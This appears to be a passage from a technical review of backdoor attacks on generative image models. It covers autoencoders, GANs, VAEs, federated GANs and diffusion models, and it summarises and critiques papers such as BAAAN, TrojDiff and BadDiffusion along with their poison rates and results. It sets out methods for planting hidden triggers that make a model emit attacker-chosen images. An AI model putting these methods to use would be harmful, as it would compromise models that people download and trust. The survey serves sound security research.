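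That chance can be negligible. Rawat and colleagues imagine a trigger whose values are all positive and a huge leak that covers every noise vector with only positive values. Each value has an even chance of being positive, so a random vector of d values falls in this region with probability 2^−d. For d = 128, a common size, this is about 3 × 10^−39. Generating a billion images per second since the Big Bang would give roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of seeing such an output.

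A leak confined to the trigger's surroundings can be smaller still. If the image changes by at most L for each unit of change in the noise, the affected neighbourhood has a radius of at least ε/L, so a generator whose output changes steeply around the trigger can leak very little. Even a ball of radius 1 at the centre of a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution, where the density is highest, has a probability of only about 2 × 10^−80. But Proposition 2 sets no upper limit on the leak, and a badly made backdoor could affect a much larger share of ordinary outputs.

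An attacker can also break one of the conditions. Rawat and colleagues describe a generator with an extra branch that recognises the trigger and switches to a second generator. This function is not continuous and leaks nothing, but anyone inspecting the network's structure can see the branch. They also warn that a supplier could prescribe an unusual noise distribution with gaps and place a trigger outside its support. Users should treat such a distribution as a warning sign.

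These probabilities weaken the argument that the possibility of a bad output does damage. If a company knows the trigger and has measured how far its effect spreads, it can often calculate that random sampling almost certainly never produced the target. A compliance department might still reject the model, but the company would find it hard to justify discarding all the data it made with the model. This reasoning would not apply if the company had used a seed that the attacker supplied.

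### No dropout during generation

Rawat and colleagues note that generative models are traditionally trained without dropout, so most generators have no dropout for Salem and colleagues' attack to exploit.

The best-known exception is pix2pix, a 2017 GAN that translates one kind of image into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. It keeps dropout on during generation to add random variation. It also trains on paired images, so the attack does not need class labels. In principle, an attacker could switch off chosen neurons in some training batches and replace the correct output images in those batches with the target.

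Such an attack would need no control over the input, and the attacker could use the dropout rate and the number of neurons to set how often it activated. This is the kind of activation Aiken and colleagues ask for. However, the attack would be harder to hide than in a classifier. A classifier that is right 92% of the time already makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 queries, so one more is easy to overlook, whereas a devil's face would stand out among 1,000 photographs of buildings. For an attacker who wants a conspicuous target, activation once in 1,000 outputs causes the same exposure as a training set with 0.1% target images.

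### Models that do take an image

An attacker plants a backdoor in an autoencoder by adding a patch to some training inputs and replacing their correct outputs with the target output, which is almost the same as changing labels in a classifier attack. Salem and colleagues used coloured squares as the patches.

In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of classifier triggers on networks that remove noise from photographs or increase their resolution. They controlled the training and taught each network to output a picture of a bug whenever the trigger was present. The loss was the sum of the errors on ordinary and triggered images. The triggers included a 16 × 16 patch in the corner of a 128 × 128 image, a faint blend containing 10% of the bug picture, a reflection, a colour shift, a photo filter and a fixed pattern of noise.

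They compared these with a trigger computed for the network itself, a single faint pattern that changed no pixel value by more than 15 out of 255. They optimised the pattern on ten images to push the network's output towards the bug. Attacks on classifiers use similar patterns to push images towards a target label, so this was also a classifier technique, but with a new objective.

The table shows how well five denoising networks still handled ordinary noisy photographs, measured by structural similarity (SSIM) between the output and the clean photograph, where 1 means identical. The backdoored networks were all trained with a method that reduces conflicts between the ordinary task and the backdoor.

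| Network | No backdoor | Patch | Blend | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIR | 0.894 | 0.737 | 0.883 | 0.894 |
| SCUNet | 0.884 | 0.767 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| MPRNet | 0.908 | 0.745 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| MIRNet | 0.917 | 0.858 | 0.894 | 0.906 |
| ESRGAN | 0.911 | 0.499 | 0.868 | 0.909 |

The patch worked as a trigger on all five networks, with a similarity of at least 0.97 between the triggered output and the bug. But it lowered the quality of ordinary outputs by between 0.06 and 0.41, enough for a user to notice in the worst cases. Jiang and colleagues conclude that classifier triggers preserve normal behaviour less well than their optimised pattern. That is clearly true of the patch, but the blend lowered ordinary quality by at most 0.04 and still reached a similarity of at least 0.90 with the bug. They report that only the optimised pattern performed well on every network when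 the task was increasing resolution.

The patch may do worse because these networks have to change every part of the output, whereas a classifier can combine evidence from anywhere in the image into one answer. A patch that covers 1/64 of the image has to influence distant pixels, while a blend already covers them. This can only be part of the explanation, because the fixed noise pattern also covered the whole image but reduced ordinary similarity to between 0.59 and 0.72 on three of the five networks. Noise may work poorly as a trigger for a network that removes noise.

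Jiang and colleagues do not count their networks as generative models like GANs and diffusion models, because the networks restore a given image instead of sampling a new one. Their results show that classifier triggers can work on a network that outputs an image, but they do not help an attacker get a trigger into random noise.

Some uses of diffusion models do start from an image that a person supplies. *Parasite* (2025) presents an attack on image-to-image diffusion models that uses steganography, as earlier attacks on classifiers had, to hide a trigger in the input image. In inpainting, where the model fills in a missing part of an image, whoever supplies the image can likewise add a trigger patch to it.

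## Experiments on autoencoders, GANs and VAEs

In *BAAAN*, Salem and colleagues first attacked autoencoders, using a patch in the input image as the trigger, and then GANs, using a trigger in the noise.

### Autoencoders

Most training batches are clean and use the loss L(x, x′) between the input x and the output x′. In the rest, the attacker adds a coloured square to a top corner of every input and compares the output with a target image x_t, so the loss becomes L(x_t, x′). The network's architecture stays the same.

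The squares measured 5 × 5 pixels on MNIST, 7 × 7 on CIFAR-10 and 20 × 20 on CelebA, whose faces Salem and colleagues scaled to 128 × 128. The squares covered between 2.4% and 4.8% of the image, so anyone who looked at an input would see the trigger. One target was a fixed picture, and the other was the negative of the input. The negative ought to be harder to produce, because the network still has to encode each image correctly to invert it.

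| Dataset | Rise in clean MSE, fixed target | Rise in clean MSE, inverted target | Backdoor MSE, fixed target | Backdoor MSE, inverted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.00069 | 0.00050 | about 0 | 0.0027 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00057 | 0.00087 | about 0 | 0.0107 |
| CelebA | 0.00077 | 0.00042 | about 0 | 0.0036 |

The first two columns of numbers compare a backdoored autoencoder with a clean one on ordinary test images, and the last two compare the triggered output with the target. On CelebA, the network with the inverted target had an MSE of 0.0031 when copying ordinary faces and 0.0036 when turning faces into negatives, so it made negatives almost as accurately as it made copies. Its error on ordinary faces was only 0.00042 higher than the clean network's, but that is an increase of about 16%, which a user with a clean copy to compare with could measure.

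The inverted target reduced the quality of ordinary outputs less than the fixed picture did on two of the three datasets, although it is the harder task. Chance differences between training runs may explain this. Salem and colleagues report one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so the table is better evidence for the general finding than for any ranking of the targets.

Salem and colleagues warn that a backdoor could help attackers evade fraud and anomaly detectors. Such a detector usually relies on an autoencoder trained only on normal data, and raises an alarm when the autoencoder reconstructs an input badly. Both of the two targets would set off this alarm, since they make the output very different from the input. A fraudster would instead need a trigger that makes the network reproduce an abnormal input faithfully. The same training method allows for this, but Salem and colleagues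 did not test it.

### GANs with a second discriminator

A GAN has no correct outputs to replace, so Salem and colleagues train a second discriminator. The first, D, receives images from the ordinary training data and images that the generator makes from ordinary noise z. The second, D_bd, receives images from the target distribution and images that the generator makes from triggered noise z_bd. Each learns to tell real from generated in the usual way, and the generator maximises

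½ E[log D(G(z))] + ½ E[log D_bd(G(z_bd))].

The first half of the sum pushes ordinary outputs towards the training data, and the second half pushes triggered outputs towards the target. The attacker releases only the generator, which has the same structure as a clean one.

The trigger value, −100, is a hundred standard deviations from the mean, so the two tasks share almost no inputs. Salem and colleagues write that other triggers would also work, but they report GAN results only for this one.

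In the main experiments, the target was a subset of the ordinary data: the digits 0 to 4 on MNIST, the classes car, bird and plane on CIFAR-10, and female faces on CelebA. The ordinary outputs of the backdoored GANs had FIDs of 4.4, 8.7 and 5.5 respectively, which were 0.8% worse than those of clean GANs on MNIST and slightly better on the other two datasets. Triggered outputs had a somewhat higher FID than the outputs of clean GANs that generated the same classes.

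This is an easy test because the backdoor only has to restrict the choice of classes, so the network doesn't need to learn a new kind of image. In a harder test, Salem and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 GAN to produce handwritten digits when triggered. The FID was 8.7 on ordinary noise and 4.6 on triggered noise, which they reported as 1.6% and 3.4% worse than clean GANs. When they used a single image as the target, the generator reproduced it with an MSE of about zero.

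The small percentage differences in FID mean little, because the two clean baselines differ by more than either effect. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the backdoored GAN's FID of 8.7 was 1.25% better than the clean GAN's, which implies a clean FID of about 8.8. In the additional run, the same 8.7 was 1.6% worse, which implies a clean FID of about 8.6. The experiments do support the conclusion that the backdoor had no large effect on ordinary quality, even with a target far from the training data.

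### Stealth plus lambda times fidelity

The two-discriminator method works only for GANs, and it needs the training data. Rawat and colleagues wanted attacks that would also work on VAEs and on models somebody else had already trained. They write the attacker's two aims as one loss:

L_adv = L_stealth + λ · L_fidelity.

The number λ sets how much the backdoor counts relative to normal behaviour. The fidelity term is the average squared distance between the output for a trigger and the output the attacker wants for it:

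L_fidelity = E‖G*(z*) − ρ(z*)‖².

Here G* is the backdoored generator, z* is a trigger, and ρ maps each trigger to a target. With one trigger and one target image, ρ always returns that image. Three methods use this loss, and they differ in the stealth term and in which weights the attacker may change.

TrAIL (training with adversarial loss) trains a new model from scratch. Its stealth term is the model's normal training loss, such as the generator's loss in a GAN, so the attacker needs the full training data and the skill to train such a model.

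ReD (retraining with distillation) starts from a clean generator G that someone else has trained. The stealth term is

L_stealth = E‖G*(z) − G(z)‖²,

where z is ordinary noise. The attacker draws a noise vector, runs the clean generator on it and trains the altered copy to give the same image. The clean generator thus supplies as many correct answers as the attacker wants, and no training data is necessary. The copy begins with the original weights, and the attacker can retrain all the layers or only some of them.

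ReX (retraining with expansion) uses the same stealth term but freezes the original weights. The attacker adds new units alongside the old ones in several successive layers. In the first of these layers, old and new units receive the same input. In the layers between, old units connect only to old units and new units only to new ones. The last expanded layer adds the two streams together:

output = σ(W·h + W*·h* + b),

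where h comes from the old units, h* from the new ones, and σ is the layer's usual activation function. Only the new weights train. They have to learn to contribute almost nothing for ordinary noise and, for the trigger, exactly the difference between the image the old network would have made and the target.

| Method | Starting point | Training data | Weights that change | Released architecture |
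|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two discriminators (BAAAN) | Untrained GAN | Needed | All | Unchanged |
| TrAIL | Untrained model | Needed | All | Unchanged |
| ReD | Trained generator | Not needed | Some or all of the existing ones | Unchanged |
| ReX | Trained generator | Not needed | Only the added ones | Extra units |

Rawat and colleagues argue that the two-discriminator method cannot corrupt a finished model. This claim is perhaps too strong, since an attacker could in principle continue training a finished GAN with a second discriminator. But the attacker would need the data and a working discriminator, which developers often don't release and which ReD and ReX don't require.

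### How the methods compare

Rawat and colleagues tested all four methods on small image generators that take 100 noise values. They used DCGAN, an early GAN built from convolutional layers, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and also attacked the decoder of a VAE trained on MNIST. The target was the devil's face. Each trigger was a vector drawn at random from the ordinary noise distribution, and the results are averages over five triggers, with λ = 1.

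Target distortion in the table below is the squared difference between the triggered output and the devil's face, summed over all pixel values. The FID is calculated from ordinary outputs. The two-discriminator method doesn't apply to the VAE, which has no discriminator.

| Attack | MNIST GAN: distortion | MNIST GAN: FID | MNIST VAE: distortion | MNIST VAE: FID | CIFAR-10 GAN: distortion | CIFAR-10 GAN: FID |
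|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.68 | – | 35.77 | – | 51.43 |
| BAAAN | 0.143 | 9.71 | – | – | 1.023 | 54.31 |
| TrAIL | 0.156 | 7.88 | 1.996 | 36.38 | 2.261 | 53.56 |
| ReD | 0.008 | 7.04 | 0.042 | 36.47 | 0.003 | 51.52 |
| ReX | 0.407 | 6.98 | 0.509 | 35.78 | 0.003 | 51.63 |

ReD has the lowest distortion, or ties for it, in all three cases. BAAAN reproduces the target better than TrAIL on both GANs, and better than ReX on MNIST. These differences are mostly too small to matter to an attacker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so even TrAIL's distortion of 2.261 comes to about 0.0007 per value. Every method produced a picture that closely resembled the devil's face. Rawat and colleagues also stopped training their own three attacks once fidelity passed a threshold, so the exact distortion depends partly on when each run stopped.

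The methods differ a little more in how they affect the quality of ordinary outputs. BAAAN raised the FID by 2.0 (27%) on MNIST and by 2.9 (6%) on CIFAR-10. TrAIL raised it by 0.2 on MNIST and 2.1 on CIFAR-10. ReD and ReX lowered it by 0.6 to 0.7 on MNIST and left it almost unchanged on CIFAR-10.

That last result suggests how noisy the scores are. Rawat and colleagues also measured the squared difference between the images that the altered and clean generators make from the same ordinary noise. For ReX on MNIST, they report 0.005 in the main comparison and 0.084 in a later one, summed over 784 pixels, so either way the two generators produce practically identical images. Such a small change could hardly improve the FID by 0.7. If that improvement is measurement noise, TrAIL's rise of 0.2 on MNIST is not meaningful, while BAAAN's rise of 2.0 is probably real.

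BAAAN does much worse here than in the original experiments, where Salem and colleagues found a rise of 0.8% on MNIST. The two results don't contradict each other, because the GANs were different and a devil's face is a more distant target than the digits 0 to 4. Rawat and colleagues were also testing a rival method against their own, and BAAAN has no setting like λ to balance the two aims. The comparison is not a replication, but it shows that BAAAN can somewhat reduce quality on a small GAN with a distant target.

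The evidence on VAEs comes from one model with 195,000 parameters. All three methods worked on it with little change in FID. They put the trigger in the latent vector and used only the decoder, as a generator. Salem and colleagues tested their patch attack on ordinary autoencoders, so neither paper tests a VAE that reconstructs an image with a patch on it.

### Where the trigger lies in the noise

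Rawat and colleagues repeated the GAN experiments with two other triggers. One was a vector of 100 zeros, at the centre of the noise distribution. The other was a vector whose 100 values all equalled 100, far outside anything a random draw would give.

With the trigger at the centre, TrAIL destroyed the ordinary outputs on MNIST, with an FID of 277.5, and missed the target on CIFAR-10, with a distortion of 257. With the distant trigger, its distortion rose from 0.16 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 2.3 to 4.5 on CIFAR-10, while its FID improved slightly. This fits the idea that a trigger far from ordinary noise, such as −100, interferes little with ordinary outputs, though the generator may need more training to hit the target. Rawat and colleagues tried other values of λ for TrAIL with both triggers and found none that balanced preserving ordinary outputs and hitting the target well.

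ReD and ReX worked with all three trigger positions. Their distortion never exceeded 0.41, and the largest rise in FID over the clean model was 4.5, for ReD with the central trigger on CIFAR-10. They are also fairly easy to tune, since any λ between 1 and 100 gave an effective attack with the original random triggers. Rawat and colleagues attribute this to the size of the GANs, which have more than 2.3 million parameters, and expect a much smaller model to need more careful tuning.

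In a harder test, Rawat and colleagues replaced the single devil's face with a distribution of target images. The triggers were vectors of 50 zeros followed by 50 random values. The targets were small greyscale pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, whose colours the researchers inverted to give a white background. To obtain a target for every trigger, they trained a separate GAN on these pictures, with 50 noise values as its input, and used it as the function ρ. The backdoored digit generator then had to turn each trigger into the item of clothing that the separate GAN produced from the same 50 random values, and produce digits for all other inputs.

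Both ReD and ReX learned to produce clothes when triggered. ReD's clothes were better, with an FID of 0.97 against 3.67 for ReX and 0.41 for the separate GAN itself. ReX disturbed the ordinary digits less, with an average squared difference of 0.86 from the clean generator's images, against 17.3 for ReD. An attacker who wants many varied targets and is choosing between the two methods therefore has to weigh the quality of the targets against the disturbance to ordinary images. Rawat and colleagues suspect that ReX's clothes are worse because its new units have to turn what would have been a digit into a piece of clothing.

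### An audio model and a large face generator

Most of these generators were simple even for their time, but Rawat and colleagues added two cases with models that people download.

Rawat and colleagues attacked a version of WaveGAN that generates one second of Bach piano music as raw audio, made up of 16,384 numbers. The target was a one-second drum sound, and they used ten different triggers. A filter at the end of the network made direct training difficult, so they worked out what the signal would have to be before the filter and trained towards that. Target distortion was almost the same for ReD (0.430) and ReX (0.421), but on ordinary piano sounds the squared difference from the clean model averaged 3,029 for ReD and 1.4 for ReX. Two recordings can sound alike and still differ greatly by this measure, for example if one starts slightly later. However, the researchers report no listening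 test, so there is no evidence that ReD's piano still sounded normal. They give no computing time for this attack.

StyleGAN, a face generator with 26.2 million parameters, produces 1024 × 1024 images. One part of the network turns 512 noise values into an intermediate vector of the same length. A copying step then passes this vector to 18 points in the part that draws the image. Because all 18 points receive the same vector, the network normally produces only faces. Earlier work had shown that giving each point a different vector can make the network draw many other things.

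Rawat and colleagues first searched for 18 vectors that make StyleGAN draw a stop sign. They then replaced the copying step with a trainable layer and trained it to output those 18 vectors for the trigger and 18 copies of a single vector for ordinary noise. They left the rest of the network unchanged. The attack took less than one day on a Tesla V100 GPU, compared with more than 41 days for the original training.

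The result was a recognisable stop sign with visible flaws in the middle of the sign and in the background. These flaws came from the search for the 18 vectors, not from the backdoor. Pixel values in ordinary outputs changed by just over 2% on average across 10,000 faces. That average could mean a faint change everywhere or a stronger one in a few places, and Rawat and colleagues give no FID for the altered StyleGAN.

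They call this a ReX attack, although it replaces a fixed copying step rather than adding units to existing layers. It shares ReX's main drawback, which is that it changes the released architecture. The new layer has 512 inputs and 9,216 outputs and adds 4.7 million parameters, an increase of 18%. A customer would see the difference immediately by comparing the file with the official StyleGAN, but might miss it if they relied on the supplier's description.

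The StyleGAN case supports the claim that corrupting a finished model can take much less computing than training one. But it covers only one model and one target, and the attack relied on a feature of StyleGAN's design that made a single layer sufficient. The day of computing it took therefore doesn't show how much an attack on a different large generator would need.

### Federated training

In federated learning, several participants train one shared model without pooling their data. Each trains a local copy and sends updates to a server, which combines them. An attacker can join as a participant, and the server cannot inspect anyone's images.

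In *On the Neural Backdoor of Federated Generative Models in Edge Computing*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) studied backdoors that one participant plants by poisoning local data and uploading the resulting gradients. They adapted the attack to networks whose membership changes, and they claim a formal proof that it is stealthy and effective. They say poisoning 5% of the attacker's own training data is enough, which would be an even smaller share of all participants' data. Their abstract doesn't include how closely the triggered outputs matched the target or how much the quality of ordinary outputs fell, so the 5% figure alone isn't enough to compare the attack with BAAAN or ReD.

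Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, use the term "backdoor attack" for a different kind of attack. Four simulated hospitals, each with 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, trained a shared GAN. Each hospital kept its own discriminator, and the server averaged only the generators. One hospital, the attacker, followed the training rules exactly but put the same 16 × 16 patch of random colours, covering 0.39% of the picture, in the bottom right corner of all its images.

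The attacker's discriminator soon learned to tell real images from generated ones by the patch, which only the real images had. Its loss fell almost to zero near the start of training, while the other discriminators' losses fluctuated as usual. Because it relied on the patch, it gave the generator no useful guidance on how to improve its images of skin lesions. The attacker's generator trained badly, and averaging spread the damage to all participants. The FID rose from 121.8 to 393.9, and the images became useless.

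This attack fails the second part of the two-part definition of a backdoor, and arguably the first as well. All outputs are bad, nobody supplies a trigger at generation, and the attacker has no particular target. Jin and Li state that their aim is a generator whose images no longer resemble the real ones. They borrowed the patch from backdoor attacks on classifiers, but used it to sabotage the generator. Their attack doesn't show that an attacker could make a federated GAN behave normally until triggered.

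The evidence of sabotage holds up reasonably well. Jin and Li's longer study, *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022), repeated the attack on a GAN that takes a diagnosis as a label. It used 3,297 skin images and 5,856 chest X-rays, again divided among four hospitals. It measured the results with LPIPS, which compares images using the internal features of a recognition network and is higher when they differ more. With a 32 × 32 patch, LPIPS rose from 0.67 to 1.04 for benign skin lesions and from 0.37 to 0.62 for healthy chests.

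A larger patch did not always do more damage. The 32 × 32 patch produced the worst skin images, and the 64 × 64 patch produced the worst X-rays. Jin and Li explain that the patch affects the shared generator only indirectly, through one discriminator, so its size matters little.

Their first defence uses the same symptom. After ten rounds, the server starts comparing the participants' generator losses, and each time one stands out, it gives that participant's updates less weight in the average. This brought the FID back to 131.7 in the first study. Changing the training loss to the Wasserstein distance, which still guides the generator when the discriminator becomes too successful, gave an FID of 110.4, though the outline of the patch still appeared in some images. Both measures together gave 102.5, better than the GAN without any attack. Jin and Li think the more stable loss probably explains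 this, but they give no result for the new loss without an attack. All the experiments had three honest participants and one attacker, so they don't show how well the server would pick out an attacker among hundreds of hospitals with very different patients.

### A common loss for GANs and diffusion models

Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Backdoor Training Paradigm in Generative Adversarial Networks*, propose that backdoor training in all generative models follows one formula:

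L = L_o + λL_b.

L_o is the model's original loss and L_b is a loss for the backdoor. They sort the terms of the losses from earlier attacks on GANs and diffusion models into these two parts. They call the result the first unified account of its kind, but it has the same form as the loss that Rawat and colleagues had already applied to both GANs and VAEs. The new part is the claim that it extends to diffusion models.

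The formula describes many attacks, but that is not much of a discovery, because nearly any training with two goals can be written as a weighted sum. The formula also omits the difference between ReD and ReX, which is the choice of network weights that the attacker may change. It doesn't cover Jin and Li's attack, where every participant uses the ordinary loss and only the images differ.

Wang and Cheng's experiments are narrower than their claim. For diffusion models, they list loss functions but report no results. For GANs, they reran published code from an earlier project that used backdoors to prove model ownership. The owner plants a secret trigger in the model and can later show that a suspected copy responds to it. The backdoor loss is 1 minus the SSIM between the triggered output and the target.

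Wang and Cheng tested a DCGAN, a network that increases image resolution and one that translates between kinds of image. Output quality on ordinary inputs barely changed in the last two, and training took 14% to 25% longer across all three. On CIFAR-10, the DCGAN's FID fell from 25.8 to 22.0 with the backdoor, which they present as a sign that the backdoor improves generation. Fine-tuning without the backdoor loss raised it to 26.5, and pictures of birds showed the same pattern, so the effect may be real, but each figure appears to come from a single run.

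None of Wang and Cheng's scores measures how well the triggered outputs match the target. They say the trigger patterns remain clearly visible after fine-tuning, but give no number for this. Their description of the set-up also mentions a cross-entropy loss and trigger images with random labels, which are used to train classifiers, not these GANs. They report that a larger λ strengthens the backdoor but may lower image quality, and that they found no uniform way to choose it.

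## Experiments on diffusion models with a trigger in the noise

An attacker can backdoor an autoencoder or a GAN by training the network to give a particular output for a chosen input. During training, a diffusion model's network never processes the starting noise and the finished image together, because it receives only one partly noisy image and a step number, from which it predicts the noise. In *TrojDiff*, Chen, Song and Li (2023) give this as one reason why the method of Salem and colleagues does not transfer directly.

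### A second noising path

The attacker has to define a second noising path, which starts at the target and ends at noise containing the trigger, and train the network to work backwards from every point on it. Training the network to react to the trigger only at the first step would not be enough, because generation can take 1,000 steps and the network keeps no memory between them. The first step would remove a little noise but leave most of the trigger, so the second step would start from a kind of image the network had not been trained on.

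BadDiffusion, the attack by Chou and colleagues, does this with one extra term. If α_t = 1 − β_t, an ordinary noising step is

x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε.

It shrinks the image slightly towards zero and adds a little noise. BadDiffusion shrinks the image towards a trigger picture r instead:

x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + (1 − √α_t) · r + √β_t · ε.

Subtracting r from both sides gives

x_t − r = √α_t · (x_{t−1} − r) + √β_t · ε.

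This is the ordinary step again, applied to the difference between the image and the trigger. The usual closed form therefore holds for that difference, and adding r back gives

x_t = √ā_t · x_0 + (1 − √ā_t) · r + √(1 − ā_t) · ε,

where x_0 is now the target. At ā_t = 0.25, which Ho and colleagues' schedule reaches around step 370, √ā_t is 0.5. The mean is then half target and half trigger, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. At the last step ā_t is about 0.00004, so the mean is 99.4% trigger and 0.6% target, and the noise is at almost full strength. The path ends at ordinary noise centred on the trigger.

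The network also has to learn a different prediction on this path. An ordinary backward step subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise, but here it must remove some of the trigger too. For poisoned examples, Chou and colleagues therefore change the correct answer from ε to ε + c_t · r, with

c_t = (1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ā_t) / β_t,

which is very close to ½√(1 − ā_t). Clean examples keep the ordinary loss. The software that generates images needs no change, because the network's own predictions now remove the trigger.

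*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), a paper on defences, describes BadDiffusion as an attack by data poisoning. That description leaves out the altered path and loss.

### BadDiffusion's results

Chou and colleagues attacked two public models from Google, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CelebA-HQ, a set of 256 × 256 images of faces. For CIFAR-10, the triggers were a grey box and a stop sign, both 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. In each poisoned example, r was a clean training image with the trigger stamped on it. To activate the backdoor, they added the trigger alone to random noise.

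They paired each trigger with five target images and fine-tuned the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. These are the results for a picture of a hat:

| Poison rate | Grey box: FID | Grey box: MSE to target | Stop sign: FID | Stop sign: MSE to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.8 | 0.241 | 14.8 | 0.241 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 0.158 | 8.3 | 0.080 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 0.0070 | 7.6 | 0.0043 |
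| 20% | 8.9 | 0.00001 | 8.2 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 10.3 | 0.00001 | 7.8 | 0.00001 |
| 90% | 19.1 | 0.00001 | 7.8 | below 0.00001 |

Chou and colleagues conclude that a poison rate of 5% is enough in most settings, but for a fine-tuned model 10% is a fairer figure. The clean model's outputs have an MSE of 0.241 relative to the hat. If every output of the backdoored model is either the hat or about that far from it, an MSE of 0.080 means that roughly two thirds of the outputs are hats, and 0.158 means roughly one third. The structural similarity scores, 0.65 and 0.31, are consistent with this estimate. Across all ten pairs of trigger and target, the same calculation gives success rates of 32% to 70% with 5% poisoning and 94% to 99% with 10%.

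At moderate poison rates, the backdoored models generated ordinary images about as well as the public clean model, or better. Most of the backdoored models' FIDs are well below the clean model's 14.83, but this doesn't show that the backdoor caused the improvement, because the backdoored models also had 50 more epochs of training. The right comparison is a clean model with the same extra training. Chou and colleagues give an FID of 28.59 for that model and call it better than the original's, which can't be right if the original's was 14.83.

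High poison rates did more harm with the grey box than with the stop sign. At a 90% poison rate, the FID was 55.4 for one target with the grey box, whereas with the stop sign it never exceeded 8.0 for any of the five targets. Chou and colleagues suggest that a simple trigger makes training more likely to collapse.

They also trained a backdoored model from scratch for 400 epochs, with the grey box as the trigger. At 5% poisoning, its MSE for the hat was 0.000003, compared with 0.158 for the fine-tuned model, but its FID was 18.0, compared with 8.5. Chou and colleagues call fine-tuning more efficient because it gives a lower FID with a comparable MSE. The MSE is comparable from about 20% poisoning upwards, but at 5% the fine-tuned backdoor mostly fails and the one trained from scratch works almost perfectly. The comparison includes no clean model trained from scratch, so the higher FID could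 come from training from scratch rather than from the backdoor.

Fine-tuning is still quick. Chou and colleagues report that 10 epochs are enough for the hat at 20% poisoning. The MSE was then 0.084, a success rate of about 65% by the same calculation. After 20 epochs, the MSE was 0.007 and the success rate about 97%.

For the face model, fine-tuned for 100 epochs, the trigger was the picture of eyeglasses and the target was a cat. With 20% poisoning, the MSE fell from 0.385 to 0.003 and the FID from 8.4 to 7.4. With a grey box as the trigger and the hat as the target, a similar result required 30% poisoning.

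Shrinking the grey box trigger made it less conspicuous but weakened the attack. In a test whose figures match those for 5% poisoning, an 18 × 18 box gave an MSE of 0.013 for the hat. A 4 × 4 box gave an MSE of 0.233, hardly better than with no backdoor. The small box changes only 48 of the 3,072 noise values, which leaves triggered noise much closer to ordinary noise. The stop sign showed no clear trend.

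All these tests put the trigger directly into the noise, which an attacker often cannot do on a victim's machine. Chou and colleagues also tested inpainting, where a person supplies the picture. A model with 10% poisoning repaired blurred or partly missing images as usual, but returned the target when the damaged image contained the stop sign.

### TrojDiff

Chen and colleagues published their attack three months after BadDiffusion. They wanted a wider choice of targets, and they built the noising path differently. TrojDiff mixes the trigger picture δ with the noise in fixed proportions, so that the noisy image on the way from the target x_0 is

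x_t = √ā_t · x_0 + √(1 − ā_t) · (γε + (1 − γ)δ).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the mixture is noise. Chen and colleagues used 0.6 for a picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the difference between such attacks as a choice of schedules, one for the trigger and one for the noise. At the point where half of the target remains, the schedules compare as follows:

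| Attack | Weight of target | Weight of trigger | Weight of noise | End of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | Trigger plus full-strength noise |
| TrojDiff, γ = 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 40% trigger, 60% noise |

TrojDiff weakens the noise to keep the values roughly between −1 and 1, the range of the image data. This makes the trigger easy to detect without checking for the Hello Kitty image itself. For a CIFAR-10 model, the squares of the 3,072 ordinary noise values add up to about 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. With the trigger blended in, they add up to at most about 1,600 on average. *DisDet* (2024) also reports that noise with this trigger differs clearly from ordinary noise.

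The alternative trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. γ is 0.1 inside the square and 1 elsewhere, so the square keeps a little randomness. Without that randomness, the model could not turn the fixed pixels into varied outputs, and a grey patch appeared in the corner of the images.

BadDiffusion makes the model produce one fixed image. TrojDiff can also make it produce images from a class in the training data or from a class outside it. Chen and colleagues chose horses as the class inside the training data for CIFAR-10, and smiling faces with heavy make-up and slightly open mouths for CelebA. They used handwritten 8s as the outside class and Mickey Mouse as the fixed image for both datasets.

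They fine-tuned public models for 100,000 training steps and compared them with clean models that had the same extra training. They also tried two samplers, the procedures that turn the network's predictions into an image. The original sampler of Ho and colleagues, also called ancestral sampling, takes all 1,000 steps and adds fresh noise along the way. DDIM, a faster sampler, can skip steps and add no fresh noise, and here it took 100 steps. The table gives figures for the blended picture before each slash and for the white square after it.

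| Dataset and sampler | FID, clean | FID, backdoored | Class in the data: success (%) | Handwritten 8: success (%) | Mickey Mouse: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 4.60 | 4.59–4.81 | 90.1 / 79.3 | 99.3 / 99.8 | 0.00001 / 0.00002 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 4.25 | 4.28–4.98 | 87.3 / 81.5 | 97.6 / 98.7 | 0.00002 / 0.00006 |
| CelebA, original | 5.88 | 5.43–5.98 | 96.9 / 92.4 | 99.2 / 99.7 | 0.00001 / 0.00027 |
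| CelebA, DDIM | 6.29 | 5.40–6.87 | 95.4 / 91.0 | 98.3 / 99.4 | 0.00011 / 0.00060 |

These results are better evidence about ordinary quality than BadDiffusion's FIDs because the clean models used for comparison had equal training. Most of the backdoored models had an FID within half a point of the clean model's, and the largest rise was 0.73.

An output counted as a success if a separate classifier assigned it to the target class. That classifier recognised only 90.0% of real test horses, so a score of 90.1% is as good as real photographs would get. The white square's 79.3% is below that level. On the faces, the classifier was only 80% accurate overall, so it is a less reliable measure of success there.

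The quality of the attack also depends on how closely the outputs resemble the target class. One measure is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the target data. In the CIFAR-10 test, the triggered outputs scored 75% with the original sampler but only 65% with DDIM, compared with 77% for real handwritten 8s. The classifier still recognised nearly all the triggered outputs as 8s, so the success rate alone does not show this loss of quality.

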